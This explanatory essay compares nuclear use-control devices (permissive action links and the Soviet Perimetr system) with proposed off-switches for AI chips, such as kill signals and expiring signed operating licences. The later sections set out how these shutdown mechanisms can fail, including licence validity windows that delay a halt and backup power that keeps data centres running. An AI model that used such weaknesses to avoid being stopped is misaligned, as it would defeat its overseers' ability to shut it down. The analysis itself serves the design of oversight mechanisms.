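# Permissive action links, Perimetr and the design of off-switches for AI hardware

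## The two failures that use control must prevent

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock, in or attached to a nuclear weapon, that blocks arming until someone enters the correct code. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) recounts that the United States adopted PALs in the 1960s because it doubted its control over the weapons it had stationed with European allies. Perimetr, known in the West as the Dead Hand, is the Soviet, now Russian, backup system for sending launch orders after an attack has killed the leadership and silenced its communications. Engineers and policy researchers now propose related controls for AI chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run AI models. One kind would send a running chip a command to stop. Another would give the chip a licence that expires, so that the chip stops unless someone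 renews the licence.

A PAL is a lock that guards against the wrong person getting hold of a weapon, while Perimetr is a spare channel for a launch order in case the right people are dead or cut off. A state can want both because they address different failures, even though the first holds a weapon back and the second helps a launch go ahead. Russia's ordinary command system, Kazbek, permits nuclear use only once command posts have received codes from at least two terminals, according to Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, and Perimetr exists for the case in which an attack has destroyed Kazbek. Ryabikhin, a Russian arms-control researcher who served in the Soviet air force, reports the defence ministry's date of 1986 for Perimetr's entry into service. He also warns that its characteristics are unknown and that most of what circulates about it is rumour, so any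 statement about how it behaves is uncertain.

### Always and never

Both devices stem from the requirement that a nuclear weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use and never otherwise. Insiders call this the "always/never rule", according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. The rule can be broken in two ways. A weapon can go off or become usable without a proper order, or a proper order can go out and nothing happens.

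Use control means the devices and procedures that allow authorized use of a weapon and prevent unauthorized use. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) covers measures that allow authorized use and "prevent or delay" unauthorized use, and the Department of Energy's *Use Control* adds that authorized use should be timely. Neither department promises a lock that holds forever, but delay is still useful because a lock that takes a thief a week to get past gives the guards a week to find him.

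Use control consists of negative control, which prevents unauthorized use, and positive control, which ensures that an authorized order takes effect. These terms are not always used this way. The Department of Defense speaks of keeping weapons "under positive control" in a broader sense that includes protection against misuse, and Bellovin quotes an American general who recalled the days before "real positive control", which Bellovin takes to mean PAL locks. Under the narrower definitions, a lock is an instrument of negative control. The PAL itself was originally called the Prohibited Action Link.

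Measures that serve one half of the rule tend to weaken the other. Suppose a checkpoint wrongly blocks one proper order in 100 and wrongly passes one improper order in 100. If an order must clear two such checkpoints in a row, an improper order gets through only once in 10,000 tries, but a proper one fails about twice in 100. If clearing either checkpoint is enough, a proper order fails only once in 10,000 tries, but an improper one gets through about twice in 100. A PAL adds a checkpoint that an order must clear, while Perimetr adds an alternative route.

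These figures assume that the checkpoints fail independently, which real ones often don't (one missile can destroy two radio stations). Even without that assumption, an extra check cannot by itself make a proper order more likely to get through, and an extra route cannot by itself make an improper order less likely to get through.

Bellovin reports that the American armed forces strongly opposed PALs at first, partly because they resented the idea that anyone should distrust them and partly because they feared that the locks would make the weapons less reliable. The generals came to accept the locks because they could then move tactical weapons close to the front, where Soviet troops might capture a bomb but could not use it. The two halves of use control therefore tend to conflict but do not always, since a lock can help readiness indirectly by letting commanders put weapons in places that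 would otherwise be too risky.

Codes also have to reach the people who need them. Bellovin puts the speed of the extremely low frequency radio that reaches submerged submarines at one bit a minute. A twelve-digit number carries about 40 bits, so sending one of the longer PAL codes over that channel alone would take about 40 minutes, longer than the roughly half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile. The difficulty of reaching submarines is one reason the US Navy went without PALs at sea, though its submarine-based missiles had a use-control system by 1997, decades after the first locks.

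Under American law, only the President can decide to use nuclear weapons, but Bellovin notes that the country has also delegated that authority as a defence against decapitation, an attack on the leadership. Without delegation, a successful decapitation could leave intact forces with nobody entitled to order a reply. Each extra person who holds the authority makes that outcome less likely but a wrongful order more likely. Some states keep weapons under tight central custody in peacetime and hand over the ability to use them as a crisis deepens. Control is then loosest when commanders are most frightened and know least about what the enemy is doing.

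### What silence does

A designer has to choose what happens when equipment breaks or a line goes dead, as well as when somebody sends an order. The Department of Defense makes roughly this distinction between reliability, which is about what must work, and safety, which is about how things fail. Safety relies mostly on passive features that work without anyone acting.

A fail-safe device leaves the system in a harmless state when a fault occurs or a signal is lost. One example in American warheads is the weaklink, a component the weapon needs in order to detonate. Engineers design it to fail in a fire or crash before the barriers that keep stray electricity away from the firing system can fail.

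In a fail-deadly system, the loss of command leads to retaliation instead of inaction. An enemy in a crisis has a reason to kill a handful of leaders if their deaths would paralyse their country's forces. Most of that reason disappears if retaliation would follow anyway, provided the enemy knows about the system and believes it works.

A kill signal is a command that must arrive for a running system to stop, whereas a dead-man's switch acts when an expected signal stops arriving. A train driver, for example, has to keep a handle or pedal pressed, and the brakes come on if he collapses and releases it. This switch is fail-safe because a stopped train is nearly always less dangerous than a runaway one. Dead-man's switches do not have to be fail-safe, though, and some are designed to cause harm, such as one that detonates a bomb when its owner lets go of a button.

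Public discussion of AI uses "kill switch" for both. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) use the term for anything that lets an organisation rapidly shut down a process it believes is contributing to harm, and they compare it with the safety systems that halt refineries and chemical plants. This definition by purpose is reasonable, but it doesn't specify whether the process stops when a message arrives or when one fails to arrive.

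*The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) blurs the same distinction. One product in the article, Agent Kill Switch from Salesforce's MuleSoft, lets an operator halt a single request, an AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks) or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. This is a kill signal, because the operator has to act. The article's "ultimate kill switch" is a dead-man's switch, because the chip can do only a limited amount of work before it needs a new cryptographically signed operating licence.

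The licence idea that Axios describes comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS (2024) sketched a version in which a hardened security module on each data-centre AI chip would stop the chip from working if its licence were out of date. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a minimal version for existing chips, with a regulator issuing the licences.

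The choice between the two mechanisms depends largely on whether a kill signal can reach the hardware. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, chooses a dead-man's switch because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that are in unknown places, behind physical shielding and off the internet. Cutting the electricity is the crudest way to stop the hardware from outside, but Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, doubt that American authorities could do it quickly within the law. The obstacles they list include the difficulty of finding the hardware and the backup power on site, which kept data centres running in two recent events after they had lost grid power.

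An expiring licence avoids the delivery problem because, to stop the chips, the authorizer (the person or body whose code or signature permits use) only has to withhold the next licence. However, the authorizer must keep delivering licences on ordinary days, when it wants the chips to keep working.

With no signal arriving, the two nuclear devices and the two kinds of chip behave as follows.

| Design | Signal in question | When no signal arrives | Does silence change anything? |
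|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | The code that unlocks the weapon | The weapon stays locked | No |
| Perimetr, once activated | Contact with the leadership and its normal command system | The system moves towards launch | Yes |
| Chip governed by a kill signal | A command to stop | The chip keeps running | No |
| Chip governed by an operating licence | A fresh licence | The chip stops when its current licence runs out | Yes |

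The wording for Perimetr is deliberately weak. On the usual account, lost contact brings a launch closer but isn't enough to cause one, because someone has to activate the system beforehand and other conditions also count. Ryabikhin mentions unconfirmed reports that the system monitors many parameters through its own sensors.

The licensed chip changes state when signals stop arriving, as Perimetr does, but its default is inaction, as with a PAL. A chip controlled by a kill signal differs on both points, because it keeps running when no signal arrives.

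Calling the PAL and Perimetr "opposite designs" therefore answers two questions at once: what each system does when it receives no signal, and whether that outcome is the safe one. An engineer can settle the first from the design documents, but the second depends on what the machine is for and who is asking. A weapon that stays locked is useless to a thief, but also to a country under attack whose codes were lost when its leaders died.

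Chip proposals mostly treat "stopped" as the harmless state. This seems right for a chip that is training a dangerous model, but less obviously right for one doing work that a hospital or an electricity company depends on. Petrie partly allows for this, since one of his security goals is that nobody should be able to exploit the locking circuits to block legitimate use.

AI hardware thus has two failures of its own, comparable to those behind "always" and "never". A missed stop is a failure to shut down when an entitled party wants it to. A false stop is a shutdown that no entitled party intended. A lost kill signal causes a missed stop. A lost licence causes a false stop, because the basic licence mechanism cannot distinguish a regulator's refusal from a broken cable.

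A longer licence lets chips run through longer outages but delays a deliberate shutdown. If each licence lasts seven days from issue, the last chip may take up to seven days to halt after the authorizer stops renewing, while a chip with a new licence can run for almost a week without a connection. A one-day licence reduces both limits to a day. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which gives operators time to restore a broken link or carry in new licences by hand on a storage device. Anyone whose chips the authorizer was trying to stop would have the same extra time.

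## Permissive action links: how a code unlocks a weapon

By the end of the 1950s the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with several NATO allies. American soldiers kept custody of the warheads, while allied crews operated many of the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. A congressional group led by Representative Chet Holifield examined this arrangement at more than fifteen nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. On 15 February 1961 Holifield sent the group's findings to President Kennedy in a letter for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961). He called the custody system "fictional", warned of unauthorized use and accidental detonations, and drew attention to the Jupiter missile bases in Italy and Turkey. The problem was legal as well as military, because American law required the United States to keep custody and control of the weapons unless hostilities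 broke out.

Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was with the inspectors. In the best-known story of the trip, an aircraft loaded with live nuclear weapons stood on a runway, ready to take off, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The details are hazy, including whether the aircraft was German or Turkish. The only evidence of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When someone asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off, he said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

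Agnew's advice makes sense if the worry is a whole allied command rather than one impulsive airman, because another pilot can take over the plane. PALs also guard against enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops, but distrust of allies came first, as Bellovin notes. The Partridge task force, which conducted an official review at the time, judged the safeguards on weapons under American control adequate but recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons that the United States had assigned to allied forces, according to a historical briefing that OpEdNews reprinted as *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*.

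In a 2005 interview with the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, Agnew said he still worried about unauthorized use by people with physical access to the weapons.

### Kennedy's order of June 1962

Two laboratories were already developing locks when General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, visited them. As Taylor (1962) reported in *Work Being Done on the Permissive Link*, Sandia had a simple combination lock that would be ready for the Jupiters by the autumn, but an intruder who knew how to take a warhead apart could defeat it in two to four hours. Livermore was designing a device that would also resist tampering, but it would take several years to develop and would not fit existing weapons. Taylor noticed that the scientists had started on their own initiative and set their own requirements. They needed guidance on which weapons to protect and who in the chain of command would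 hold the code.

Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, put the choices to the president on 29 May 1962. He listed four things a lock might be for, in order of technical difficulty:

1. stopping a single psychotic individual;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. preventing unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle;
4. making a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it by force.

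Wiesner thought existing measures already met the first aim, at least in part. The fourth could not be met until someone developed a weapon that would destroy itself when a thief tried to bypass the lock. He therefore set no single objective and asked how much the best available equipment could do, and how soon.

He costed five programmes. The smallest covered the Jupiter warheads in Italy and Turkey and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. It would cost about $3 million and be finished by June 1963. The largest covered every nuclear weapon the United States had dispersed or committed to NATO, including those of its own units, and would cost about $23 million and be finished by August 1964. Kennedy chose the largest on 6 June. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (NSAM 160, 1962) orders devices for weapons with "both non-U.S. and U.S. forces" and urgent research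 into better ones.

PALs arose from distrust of allies, not from fear of a mad American general as the popular story has it, but that distrust doesn't fully explain Kennedy's order. By the time he signed it, the locks were also going onto American units' weapons, and Wiesner expected them to give "probably decisive" protection against individual psychotics.

### The 1961 design, step by step

The earliest design on the public record predates both Kennedy's order and Holifield's letter. Agnew argued for coded locks in a memo sent to Major General A. D. Starbird with a letter of 5 January 1961, and an appendix described a prototype.

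In an implosion weapon, a shell of conventional explosive squeezes a core of fissile material. The detonators around the shell have to fire at almost exactly the same moment, which takes a sudden burst of high-voltage current. A bank of capacitors called the X-unit supplies the burst, much as a capacitor powers a camera flash. The X-unit stays empty until someone arms the weapon, and charging it is part of arming. The lock in the prototype controls whether this charging can happen:

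1. An operator sends a code through a connector in an easily reached part of the weapon, such as the warhead's protective cover.
2. A cable carries the signal to a decoder, a small electronic or electromechanical receiver that the builders have put somewhere hard to reach inside the weapon.
3. The decoder checks the signal against its setting, which authorized staff can change.
4. If the two match, a switch at the decoder's output closes and completes the arming circuits. Otherwise the switch stays open and the capacitors cannot charge.

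The designers chose different circuits for the switch to interrupt in different weapons. In older "capsule" weapons, which kept the fissile material apart from the explosive until arming, the switch would interrupt part of the electrical supply and the nuclear arming circuits. In weapons with a high-voltage battery, it would interrupt the circuit that operated a safety switch. The protection came from the decoder's location, since anyone trying to bypass it would have to take the bomb apart and put it back together. Later designers added protective skins and ways for the weapon to disable itself.

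A lock on the arming circuits keeps the weapon in its safer, uncharged state until the right code arrives. The main problem with a lock at the last step, between the charged capacitors and the detonators, is that someone could charge the X-unit without a code, leaving only one barrier between the stored energy and the detonators. Such a lock might also need a switch for each detonator, and some bombs of the period had a great many (the Mark 5 had 92). Modern warheads, with only two detonation points, largely avoid the need for many switches but not the charging problem.

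Bellovin draws the broader lesson that designers of access controls should find the one step that every use requires and block use there. Charging the capacitors is such a step, because a weapon of this kind cannot detonate as designed without it.

### From combination locks to Category F

American engineers built several generations of these devices. The first were mechanical combination locks. Some covered the socket for an arming plug, which completes the weapon's circuits, and others blocked the space where a crew had to insert firing components. The coded switches that followed are grouped into lettered categories. The table marks where public descriptions are incomplete.

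| Type | Code length | How the crew enters it | Limit on wrong tries | Group codes | Training and disabling codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three digits at first, later four or five | By hand at the weapon | None reported | No | No |
| Category A, for missiles | Four digits (five in some accounts) | Portable device plugged into the weapon | None reported | No, one code | None reported |
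| Category B, for bombs | Four digits | Remotely, from the cockpit | On later models | No, one code | None reported |
| Category C, possibly a late Category B | Six digits | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | Not reported |
| Category D | Six digits | At the weapon or from a cockpit | Yes | Yes, six unlocking codes | Both |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Not reported | Yes | Apparently as Category D | Apparently as Category D |

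Category B needed fewer wires than Category A, which made cockpit control practical. A crew could also use the cockpit controls to check the code, relock the weapon or set a new code.

Much of the lock's security comes from the limit on wrong tries. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so a thief who could test one every ten seconds would try them all in about 28 hours. Testing every six-digit code at the same rate would take nearly four months. If the weapon disables itself after a handful of errors, the thief can test only a handful of codes.

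Group codes let a commander unlock some weapons and leave others locked. Suppose one warhead accepts codes 1 and 2, and another accepts codes 2 and 3. Broadcasting code 2 unlocks both, while broadcasting code 1 unlocks only the first. Accepting several codes weakens security slightly. A Category D switch accepts any of six codes out of a million six-digit possibilities, so a random guess succeeds about once in 167,000 tries instead of once in a million. A training code gives crews a realistic response in an exercise without unlocking anything, and a disabling code puts the weapon out of action.

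The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website, describes PALs as needing two different codes at nearly the same time, so that no one person can arm a weapon. That may well be true of some types. Some four-digit mechanical locks let two people each know half the number, but the public descriptions of Categories A and B mention a single code.

Public accounts of how the later switches work inside are mostly conjecture. Bellovin, a computer-security researcher who has never held a security clearance, worked from open publications and documents he obtained through freedom-of-information requests. He concluded that he still knew nothing definite about how PALs work, and he calls his own designs hypotheses.

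In his first hypothesis, the early PALs used rotors like those in Second World War encryption machines, because engineers in 1962 understood that technology well and could rely on it. The high-voltage path would connect to the detonators only when the rotors were in the right positions. In newer models, a microprocessor would control the switches. The 1961 memo supports the general idea of a code-operated switch but places it further upstream, in the arming circuits. The memo describes only a prototype, so production models may differ.

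Bellovin's second hypothesis is that the weapon encrypts its stored firing sequence and the PAL code helps decrypt it. This would be harder to bypass, because a thief who rewired the bomb would still lack the sequence. Bellovin found no published evidence that any PAL encrypts the timing of the detonators. He doubts the idea would work well, because modern two-point warheads have few timings to hide and a failed detonation could still scatter uranium or plutonium.

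He is more confident that PALs do not use public-key cryptography, in which one key locks a message or proves who sent it and a different key unlocks or checks it. No known public-key system is secure with keys of six or twelve digits. Engineers built a prototype public-key PAL in the late 1980s, but it never entered service.

### The enabling code and the order to use the weapon

An enabling code physically unlocks a weapon. An order to use the weapon is a message from someone entitled to give that order, along with proof that the message is genuine. In news reports, "the nuclear codes" nearly always refers to the codes used to prove that an order is genuine.

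The codes an American president carries prove his identity but do not unlock any weapon. When he orders nuclear use, he identifies himself with codes from a card nicknamed the "biscuit", and the order then goes out through the military command system (IBTimes UK, *Who Controls the Nuclear Codes*, 2026). The briefcase that travels with him, the "football", contains no PAL codes either, according to Bellovin. Enabling codes reach the crews by a separate route.

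Orders to use American weapons that allied crews would deliver travel by two routes. Under the Department of Defense's 1996 manual, NATO commanders send mission authority to the allied unit, while American commanders send transfer and release authority to the American soldiers who guard the weapon. The guards hand the weapon over only when a valid order has come by both routes, and they remain responsible for it until they receive authority to release it for use. This procedure is a better safeguard than an armed sentry alone, and the PAL is a backstop in case someone overpowers or ignores the guards.

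A weapon can also be unlocked long before anyone orders its use. When B-1 bombers stood on nuclear alert, ground staff unlocked the PALs in their bombs before take-off because the designers had left the PAL controls out of the cockpit, apparently to save money. After that, a separate coded switch in the aircraft kept the crew from releasing a usable weapon until they received an authorization code.

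Bellovin suggests that the authorization message could carry both a digital signature, which proves who sent it, and the key for decrypting PAL codes already stored at the base. Crews would then be able to unlock their weapons only after receiving a genuine order. He infers this from what would be sensible and cites no document showing that the armed forces do it.

A PAL only checks whether a code is correct, so a thief with a stolen code can unlock the weapon, while a loyal officer who copies down one digit wrongly cannot. It does not check whether an order is lawful or wise. Officers have a duty to refuse unlawful orders, but according to IBTimes UK, no formal mechanism lets a senior officer veto an order from the president. Since valid codes will accompany a president's order, a PAL strengthens the president's control over everyone else but does not restrain the president.

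A 2020 US Strategic Command instruction treats the command system as something to test, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026). The instruction defines a probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every action needed to commit the weapon. When unlocking is one of those actions, a late or garbled enabling code would presumably lower that probability.

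### Slow deployment, and the weapons without PALs

In 1962 Wiesner had tried to answer the armed forces' fears about reliability by arguing that the devices were too simple to make the weapons less reliable, and that getting the code to the crew was a matter of communication and management. He reasoned that wherever headquarters could transmit a "go" order, it should be able to transmit a number. In an emergency it could also give the combination to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would make the weapon as ready to use as it had been before locks. Freedom of deployment eventually won the generals over. They could move locked weapons near the front and, in a crisis, spread them out to make them harder for an enemy to destroy.

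The Cuban missile crisis came four months after NSAM 160. Some PALs were in service by then, but the Jupiter missiles in Turkey had none, although Holifield had warned about them and they were in the smallest of Wiesner's five programmes. The United States controlled the warheads and Turkey controlled the missiles. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander in Turkey to destroy the missiles if necessary to prevent a launch without the president's explicit permission.

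In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme the highest national priority. That August, in the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials put off a decision on locks for the Minuteman, a long-range missile based in the United States, until they had a feasibility report. Wiesner had estimated that the whole European programme would be finished in August 1964, but in July 1964 the Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964) enclosed a modified installation schedule with requirements running into 1966.

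In 1974, during a confrontation between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the American defence secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no PALs and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. Deployment took another two years to complete. In 1981 mechanical combination locks still guarded about half the American nuclear weapons in Europe, nearly twenty years after Wiesner had proposed such locks as an interim measure.

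For weapons kept in the United States, the concern was insiders rather than foreign seizure. Officials were taking that risk seriously by the early 1970s, which led them to add coded controls to bombers and land-based missiles by about the middle of the decade. The controls depended on keeping the codes secret, but the unlocking code at missile silos was reportedly 00000000.

The Navy mostly relied on its crews rather than PALs. Getting codes to submarines was difficult, no foreign troops had custody of its weapons at sea, and capture was unlikely. Launching a submarine's missiles took several keys, loudspeaker announcements and the participation of most of the crew, so a lone officer could hardly do it unnoticed. This procedure protects against one person or a small group, but not against a crew that agrees to act together. The Navy did use PALs for a few weapons, such as nuclear depth charges,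 when it brought them ashore. On paper, the programme Kennedy ordered also covered the weapons of attack aircraft on carriers in European waters.

Submarine crews now need an authorization code from outside the vessel to launch, as land-based missile crews do, according to the 2020 revision of the Department of Defense's handbook. Previously, their only check was one another. The handbook treats these controls separately from PALs. Its official definition of a PAL covers devices that block arming, launching or both. Most modern American PALs contain a switch that accepts multiple codes. Not every weapon system has every kind of use control.

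## Perimetr: how a launch could be ordered after the leadership was dead

If crews cannot launch without a code from above, an enemy can prevent retaliation by killing the people who send the code. In the early 1980s Soviet leaders feared that the Pershing II, an American missile intended for bases in Western Europe, could do this almost without warning. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, a student essay that relies heavily on David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), gives its flight time to Moscow as six minutes. The leaders' health and nerves were also a worry. Leonid Brezhnev had dreaded having to order a retaliatory strike, and Konstantin Chernenko, who led the country in 1984 and early 1985, spent most of that time in hospital.

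A state that fears such an attack can plan to fire as soon as its radars report incoming missiles (launch on warning), or to absorb the attack and reply with whatever survives. The better evidence suggests that the Soviet Union preferred to absorb an attack first, although Beudot writes that it relied on launch on warning before Perimetr. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, dates this preference to the early 1970s. Podvig, an independent specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, has also published handwritten notes by Gennady Khromov, who worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission from the 1960s. Khromov wrote that an order to retaliate could go out only after the first nuclear explosions on the country's territory, according to Podvig's website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019).

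This plan required both the missiles and the launch order to survive a first strike. Hardened silos protected the missiles, and the Soviet Union built reserve command posts and many separate communication channels, including Perimetr, to protect the order.

### From advance permission to launch

Podvig uses the name Perimetr only for the rockets that carry the launch order. Most other writers use it for the whole arrangement, as the following steps do:

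1. A high authority gives permission in advance. Podvig calls this the preliminary command. Hoffman calls it the "permission sanction" in a passage that Peck quotes in *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*. It launches nothing, but it lets command posts act on their own later if certain conditions hold.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) lists seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors, and Beudot adds sensors for light.
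3. The system tries to contact the political and military leaders. If they answer, the decision stays with them.
4. If the links are dead, authority passes to a few duty officers in a hardened underground bunker. Hoffman describes the bunkers as concrete globes, or *shariki*, and Beudot puts the crew at three.
5. The officers launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets broadcast the launch order as they cross the country, and the surviving missiles in silos fire without any action by their own crews. Later versions could also reach mobile missiles, submarines and bombers.

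Perimetr is an extra route for a launch order, but it can be used only if every one of its conditions is met. A broken telephone line in peacetime does not lead to a launch order, because nobody has given permission and no sensor has detected an explosion. Neither does an explosion over one city while the general staff still answers. The conditions protect less well against a mistaken launch if a single event could falsely satisfy several of them.

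Accounts differ on when the permission would come. ABC News, drawing on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build the system, reports that officials would switch it on in a crisis. Podvig writes that they would normally wait until the early-warning system had detected a missile attack. The difference matters because a crisis can last for weeks, while a missile attack is over within the hour. If officials switched the system on in a crisis, the crew might hold conditional authority for a long time, with only the sensors, the check for silent links and its own judgement left to prevent a launch.

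### The test of November 1984

On 13 November 1984 American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles that took off 40 minutes apart, in what looked like a routine test. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair 1993), an opinion article in the *New York Times*, identified the launches as an exercise of Perimetr. Bruce Blair, then at the Brookings Institution, had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials had corroborated key details.

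By Blair's account, the general staff began the exercise from a simulated war room in Leningrad. It sent what he calls a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station in the Moscow military district, which enabled the station to act alone. The station then sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site, in this case a converted SS-20. The rocket flew within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order, and one SS-18 flew from its silo to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

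The exercise is good evidence that the radio relay worked, but much weaker evidence of how the officers in the bunker would act in a real attack, because a crew in a planned test doesn't have to decide whether to join a nuclear war.

Sources disagree about when the system entered service. Beudot, citing Hoffman, says development began in 1974 and combat duty in 1985, while Ryabikhin reports that the Russian defence ministry gives the date as 1986. A KPBS radio interview (2009) dates the system's construction to 1984, the year of the test. A hobbyists' wiki, HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, lists seven flight tests between 1979 and 1986, one only partly successful. If the tests did continue until 1986, the system may have gone on duty in 1985 and been formally accepted a year later, but the wiki is too weak a source to settle the matter.

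The location of the first crews is also uncertain. Beudot puts them beneath the Ural Mountains in 1985. But according to a unit history that Podvig translated, construction of the best-known Ural bunker, Object 1335 inside the mountain Kosvinsky Kamen, started only in 1982. In 1993 Blair still described command posts in the Urals as under construction. He placed the radio bunker that would receive the activating message about 40 miles south of Moscow, and the early crews may well have been in that bunker.

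### Who made the last decision

Blair's article is the main source for the idea of a doomsday machine. He wrote that once the general staff had activated the radio station, electronic devices would detect the break in communications and any nearby nuclear explosions, compose a launch order with codes, and transmit it. The command rockets would then fire automatically. A small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", but everything else was automatic.

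Yarynich and Hoffman give the officers in the bunker a larger role, saying they had to choose to launch the command rockets after the other conditions were met. Hoffman told ABC News that the officers were a "human firewall" with criteria to apply, and that the system "wasn't fully automatic". Yarynich saw them as a last chance for someone to refuse. According to Beudot, who cites Hoffman's book, Yarynich doubted that the officers would launch at all, since there would be little point once half the world was destroyed.

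Both versions have people in the bunker, but they differ over whether those people would have decided whether to launch or only followed a procedure. The wiring alone is not enough to determine which. Hoffman acknowledged that a well-drilled crew might simply press the button once its short checklist was complete. Yarynich had worked on the system, so his description of the procedure deserves more weight than an outsider's, but he could only guess what the officers would have done, because they never faced the choice.

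Some evidence suggests that Soviet officers didn't follow such signals blindly. Podvig retells an episode from Yarynich's book in which the Rocket Forces' command centre issued a preliminary command by mistake. One missile division raised its readiness, but the others recognised the error and did not. However, this happened in peacetime, when a mistake was by far the most likely explanation.

Soviet designers and officials considered a fully automatic system. Hoffman told ABC News that a design named Dead Hand would have let a computer make the whole decision, and that the Soviet leadership rejected it. Drawing on Podvig's book, The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) describes an early variant that, once activated, would launch the command rockets unless a stop order arrived within a set time. Designers dropped the idea because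 they feared that nobody would be able to halt the process. The stop order would have been a kill signal that might not have got through in a nuclear war.

The proposal came up again after the 1984 test. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, head of the Communist Party's department for the arms industry, complained in an internal document that a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. The country's leaders would have switched the system on in a crisis. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2006) published the document, and Podvig concluded there that the Soviet Union never built such a system. The complaint is strong evidence that no fully automatic system was operating in 1985, since Belyakov is very unlikely to have lobbied for something the country already had.

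Podvig has since become less categorical. In 2006 he insisted that Perimetr had never had an "automatic response". In 2026 he writes that the procedure could in principle run without people once someone had issued the preliminary command, and that this capability already existed in the 1980s, although the armed forces did not use it. Part of the change comes from his using the name only for the rockets, which can be a plain communications link even if the command posts that launch them have an automatic mode. Even so, he now describes an automatic capability that was built but not switched on, rather than one that was never built, and this fits better with what Blair heard from his interviewees.

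Podvig also doubts that it matters much at this stage whether an officer sees a red light and turns a key or a wire carries the signal to the lock, if the rule is to launch when the light comes on. Yarynich would answer that an officer can notice something the sensors missed, or can refuse to launch. The strength of that answer depends on whether officers have the information, time and freedom to use their judgement. Three people sealed in a bunker with dead telephone lines would have little information beyond what the sensors gave them.

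### Time to wait, and the cost of secrecy

According to Hoffman, the main purpose was to take pressure off an ageing leader who had a few minutes to judge an uncertain warning. He described the leader's reasoning to ABC News as "If it's a flock of geese, I won't make a mistake." The leader could give permission in advance and wait. If the warning was false, nothing would launch because there would be no explosions, but if it was real and he died, others would retaliate.

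A calculation shows why this would encourage a leader to wait. Let *p* be his estimate of the chance that the warning is real, and *q* the chance that a real attack would leave nobody able to retaliate if he waited. Let *R* be how bad he thinks a failure to retaliate would be, and *W* how bad he thinks it would be to start a nuclear war by mistake. If an immediate launch is sure to succeed, he prefers it to waiting only when *pqR* is greater than (1 − *p*)*W*. Suppose he considers the two outcomes equally bad. If *q* is 0.9, he will launch once he is about 53 per cent sure that the attack is real. If a backup system cuts *q* to 0.1, he will wait until he is about 91 per cent sure.

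The numbers are invented, and *W* should probably be far larger than *R*, but the direction of the effect would be the same with other values, as long as the leader trusts the backup. He also has to accept that, in return for the extra time, officers he may never have met could order the strike.

Blair, who had called Perimetr a doomsday machine in 1993, accepted this argument in 2009. He told ABC News that the system had made a Soviet launch on a false warning less likely and so, in a sense, "made everyone safer". He still thought its existence was a symptom of grave danger, because both countries kept thousands of weapons ready for immediate launch. Peck suggests a less comforting motive, that Soviet planners feared a leader might lose his nerve and never give the order.

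Perimetr could not have deterred an American attack on the leadership while the Americans didn't know about it. The Soviet Union kept the system secret partly because officials worried that the United States would try to disable it. When the journalist Nicholas Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey replied that he hoped to God the Soviets had been "more sensible than that". Belyakov had seen the problem in 1985, and his proposal for an automatic system included notifying the adversary.

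Perimetr's other purpose was to let a leader wait more calmly, and it could do this in secret because only he had to know that the backup existed. The secrecy therefore fits Hoffman's view that deterrence was not the aim, but doesn't prove it, since governments also keep secrets that undermine their own strategy.

### The American equivalent

The United States also had command rockets, in its Emergency Rocket Communications System, which operated from the 1960s until 1991. The rockets carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. In the system's later years they were Minuteman II missiles in Missouri. On orders from higher command, launch crews could load a recorded message into a transmitter and fire the rocket, which would broadcast the message to bombers, missile crews and other forces within range.

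The American rockets did roughly the same job as the Soviet ones until the message arrived. After that, an American missile crew still had to check that the order was genuine and carry out the launch, whereas a Soviet silo missile could fire on the rocket's signal alone. The American system also had no sensor network to establish that the leaders were dead and pass authority to a bunker.

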